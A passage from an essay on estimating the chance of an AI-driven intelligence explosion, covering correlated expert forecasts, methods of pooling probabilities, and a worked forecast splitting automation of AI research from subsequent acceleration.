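Companies also choose which data to publish. If they release figures only when research is going well, readers will see impressive numbers whether or not there is a lasting acceleration. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring standardised reports, which would also cover the disappointing months. Cunningham and colleagues say the most useful figures would show how fast algorithms are improving, what share of technical advances AI produces, and how research budgets divide among people, experiments and AI labour. They found no public data on spending on AI labour.

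A change of mind can be informative because it suggests that the person's statements depend on evidence. Someone who has predicted an imminent intelligence explosion every year since 2005 would probably have predicted one this year regardless of the evidence, so this year's prediction has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change our estimate. But people also change their minds when they change employers or when their friends change their minds, so a change of mind doesn't always reflect new evidence.

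In 80,000 Hours' review, every group had moved its AGI forecasts closer in recent years. The 2023 forecast from Samotsvety, a team of unusually successful forecasters, put AGI considerably earlier than its 2022 forecast did. Many of these forecasters were presumably reacting to ChatGPT and the models that followed. A reader who has already taken ChatGPT into account shouldn't adjust again each time another group revises its forecast because of it.

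### How many independent opinions there are

If ten leaders made the prediction described above and the reader treated each as independent evidence, the reader would apply the ratio of 1.29 ten times, raising the probability from 20% to about 76%. That increase would be far too large if the leaders had read the same papers, watched the same trends and talked to one another.

A formula from survey statistics gives a rough correction. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits it to Kish's work of 1965:

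effective number of opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of people and r is the average correlation between their errors. The result is the number of people with independent errors whose average would be as reliable as the whole group's. It equals n when r is 0 and falls to 1 when r is 1, because everyone then makes the same mistake.

With r at 0.6, ten leaders count as 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6 independent opinions. With r at 0.2, 300 survey respondents count as 300 / 60.8, or about 5. Other values of r give quite different results:

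| Average correlation of errors (r) | 10 people | 300 people | Most that any number of people can count for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 18.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The limit in the last column is 1/r. A survey's size therefore matters much less than its variety. Three people with independent errors would provide more evidence than 300 whose errors have a correlation of 0.4. As a rough shortcut, the reader could apply the leaders' ratio 1.6 times rather than ten times, which would raise the 20% to about 27%.

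These values of r are illustrative. Measuring r requires knowing how wrong people were, and nobody knows that for takeoff yet. Agreement alone doesn't prove that r is high, since people may agree because they are right. The formula also assumes that everyone is about equally reliable and gets equal weight, and that each pair of people has roughly the same correlation. The last assumption would fail if the profession were split into two camps, each with its own favourite arguments.

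Kohli could measure r because the test had an answer key, the majority view of 100 people. Nine AI models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while the expected number for independent judges was less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would almost certainly have been right.

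Human experts may be more varied than language models, but the same mathematics applies to them. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) found that the upper bounds on what dependent sources can contribute tend to be "remarkably low".

*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* proposes asking people for their own estimate and their guess at everyone else's average. The two answers help separate what the group knows in common from what each person knows privately. For example, a researcher who says 40% but expects the others to average 15% probably has information or arguments that she thinks they lack. A survey on takeoff could easily add the second question.

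### Ways of pooling probabilities

Even independent forecasts can produce different totals, depending on how one combines them. Besides the median and the mean, forecasters often use the average of log odds. This method converts each probability to odds, takes the logarithm, averages the logarithms and converts the result back to a probability. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. Five invented forecasts of a fast takeoff show how the methods differ:

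| Forecasts | Median | Mean | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 60% | 10% | 19% | 10% |
| The same, but with 0.01% instead of 1% | 10% | 19% | 4% |
| The same, but with 99% instead of 60% | 10% | 27% | 21% |

When a sceptic's forecast goes from 1% to 0.01%, the mean barely changes, while the average of log odds falls by more than half. That sensitivity is desirable if the sceptic has excellent reasons for such an extreme forecast, but disastrous if the sceptic mistyped it. The median does not change in either case.

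The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends taking the mean of experts' probabilities. If one expert has the right model of the world and the others add nothing, but nobody can tell which expert it is, the mean is the correct answer. Averaging log odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging their log odds gives every event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%.

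Commenters on the essay pointed out that the median and the average of log odds have beaten the mean on Metaculus' yes-or-no questions. One commenter also simulated experts who watch the same evidence unfold but stop at different times. Averaging log odds worked better in that simulation because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from experts who had watched longer.

You can't tell from the numbers alone whether an outlier is mistaken or better informed. In one commenter's example, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. Another commenter replied with a case where the forecasts are much the same but the outlier is right. Asked about the chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence, nine people see a long sequence and guess 1 in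 100 million, but the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the COVID virus.

Sometimes the best answer lies outside the range of the forecasts. Suppose two experts both start at 10%, and each moves to 25% after finding a separate piece of evidence. Each piece triples the odds, so together they multiply the odds by nine, and the combined probability should be 50%. If the experts had started at 50% and moved down to 25%, the combined answer would be 10%.

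Statisticians often push a pooled forecast further from 50%, which they call extremizing. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that a small push is more likely to help than to hurt when forecasters hold different information. Extremizing is risky for takeoff forecasts because the forecasters share much of their information. Also, if they began with a low estimate and evidence moved them up to 20%, extremizing would mistakenly push the result back toward zero.

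For takeoff, it seems best to use the median within a survey, since a few careless answers could badly distort the mean, and to use the mean across sources. The sources disagree about basic questions, such as whether computing power limits research, and an outsider can't tell which has the right model. Elaborate weights are hard to justify. According to *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data*, simple methods that assume equal skill or independence hold up well when there is little past data, possibly because estimating skill and correlation introduces its own errors.

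### Splitting the question in two

A forecast of takeoff becomes easier to check if one divides it into two parts:

chance of both = chance that AI research is automated by a date × chance of acceleration, given that it is

Each part calls for different sources. Automation would happen inside the companies, so their data and staff are the best guide to when it will arrive. Whether acceleration follows depends on diminishing returns and computing power, so the sources to use are models and forecasters who have answered that question directly. Clark's 60% covers only the first part. In METR's pilot study, both groups gave about a one in five chance for the second. Multiplying the two gives about a 12% chance of an intelligence explosion, far below 60%.

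The two conditions have to match, but they don't quite. An AI that can build its own successor, as in Clark's forecast, is more capable than one that only beats people on month-long research projects, as in the pilot. The pilot also counted only acceleration before 2029. So the right number for the second part is probably higher than 20%.

Averaging each part separately can also go wrong. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance to automation arriving on time and 10% to acceleration following it, while another gives 90% to both. Their overall forecasts are 1% and 81%, which average 41%. Averaging the parts first gives 50% for each, and a product of only 25%. The second calculation gives both forecasters equal weight on acceleration. But if automation does arrive on time, the forecaster who gave it 90% will have been much closer to the truth, so that person's view of what happens next should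 get more weight.

### A procedure and a worked forecast

A reader who wants a number could proceed as follows:

1. Write down an event with a date and a measure, such as progress becoming three times as fast.
2. Split it into automation and what follows, and find forecasts that address each part directly. Check the original wording, because summaries slip. 80,000 Hours, for instance, turns the survey result about the feedback argument into a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion.
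3. Count people who share the same information, or who have signed the same documents, as fewer than they are.
4. Give little weight to statements that the speaker would have made anyway.
5. Average the remaining sources under several sets of weights, multiply the two parts and report the whole range.

As an example, take the chance that AI can do all of AI research by the end of 2028 and that, within two years of that point, AI progress becomes at least three times as fast as before. Three sources can supply a figure for the first part:

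| Source | Figure used | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers surveyed in 2023 | 5% | Their median for an AI able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, so generous for 2028 |
| Clark | 60% | His forecast, which he gave as a minimum |
| Trends in measured ability | 40% | A judgement, based on tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028, as Chan and colleagues report, with a discount because full automation requires more |

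Weighting the three sources equally gives 35%. Giving one source 60% of the weight and the other two 20% each gives 23% if the favored source is the survey, 37% if it is the trends, and 45% if it is Clark.

For the second part, the pilot study suggests a low figure of 20%. A reasonable high figure is 60%. Under Chan and colleagues' central estimates of diminishing returns, progress would be about three times as fast roughly a year after full automation. The pilot's experts also thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not if AI could replace human researchers. The high figure is only 60% because a shortage of computing power could still prevent the acceleration. Giving the high figure 20%, 50% or 80% of the weight produces a combined estimate of 28%, 40% or 52%, respectively.

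| Chance of automation by the end of 2028 | Acceleration at 28% | Acceleration at 40% | Acceleration at 52% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% (survey favoured) | 6% | 9% | 12% |
| 35% (equal weights) | 10% | 14% | 18% |
| 45% (Clark favoured) | 13% | 18% | 23% |

The forecast is therefore about 14%, with a range from 6% to 23%. Using only the 2023 survey for the first part and the low figure for the second gives 1%, while combining Clark's forecast with the high figure gives 36%. The right-hand columns probably deserve somewhat more weight than the left-hand one, because automation by 2028 would itself suggest that the people who expected fast progress had understood something.

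This covers only one route to a threefold acceleration. AI might also take over research in 2029, or speed it up that much without ever doing all of it. If there is a 10% chance of a threefold acceleration by the end of 2030 even when research isn't fully automated by the 2028 date, the middle forecast for that acceleration rises to about 21%, with a range of 14% to 29%.

Company data should narrow the uncertainty about automation over the next two years. Uncertainty about what follows is harder to reduce, but companies can learn more before full automation. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, to see which holds them back. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.
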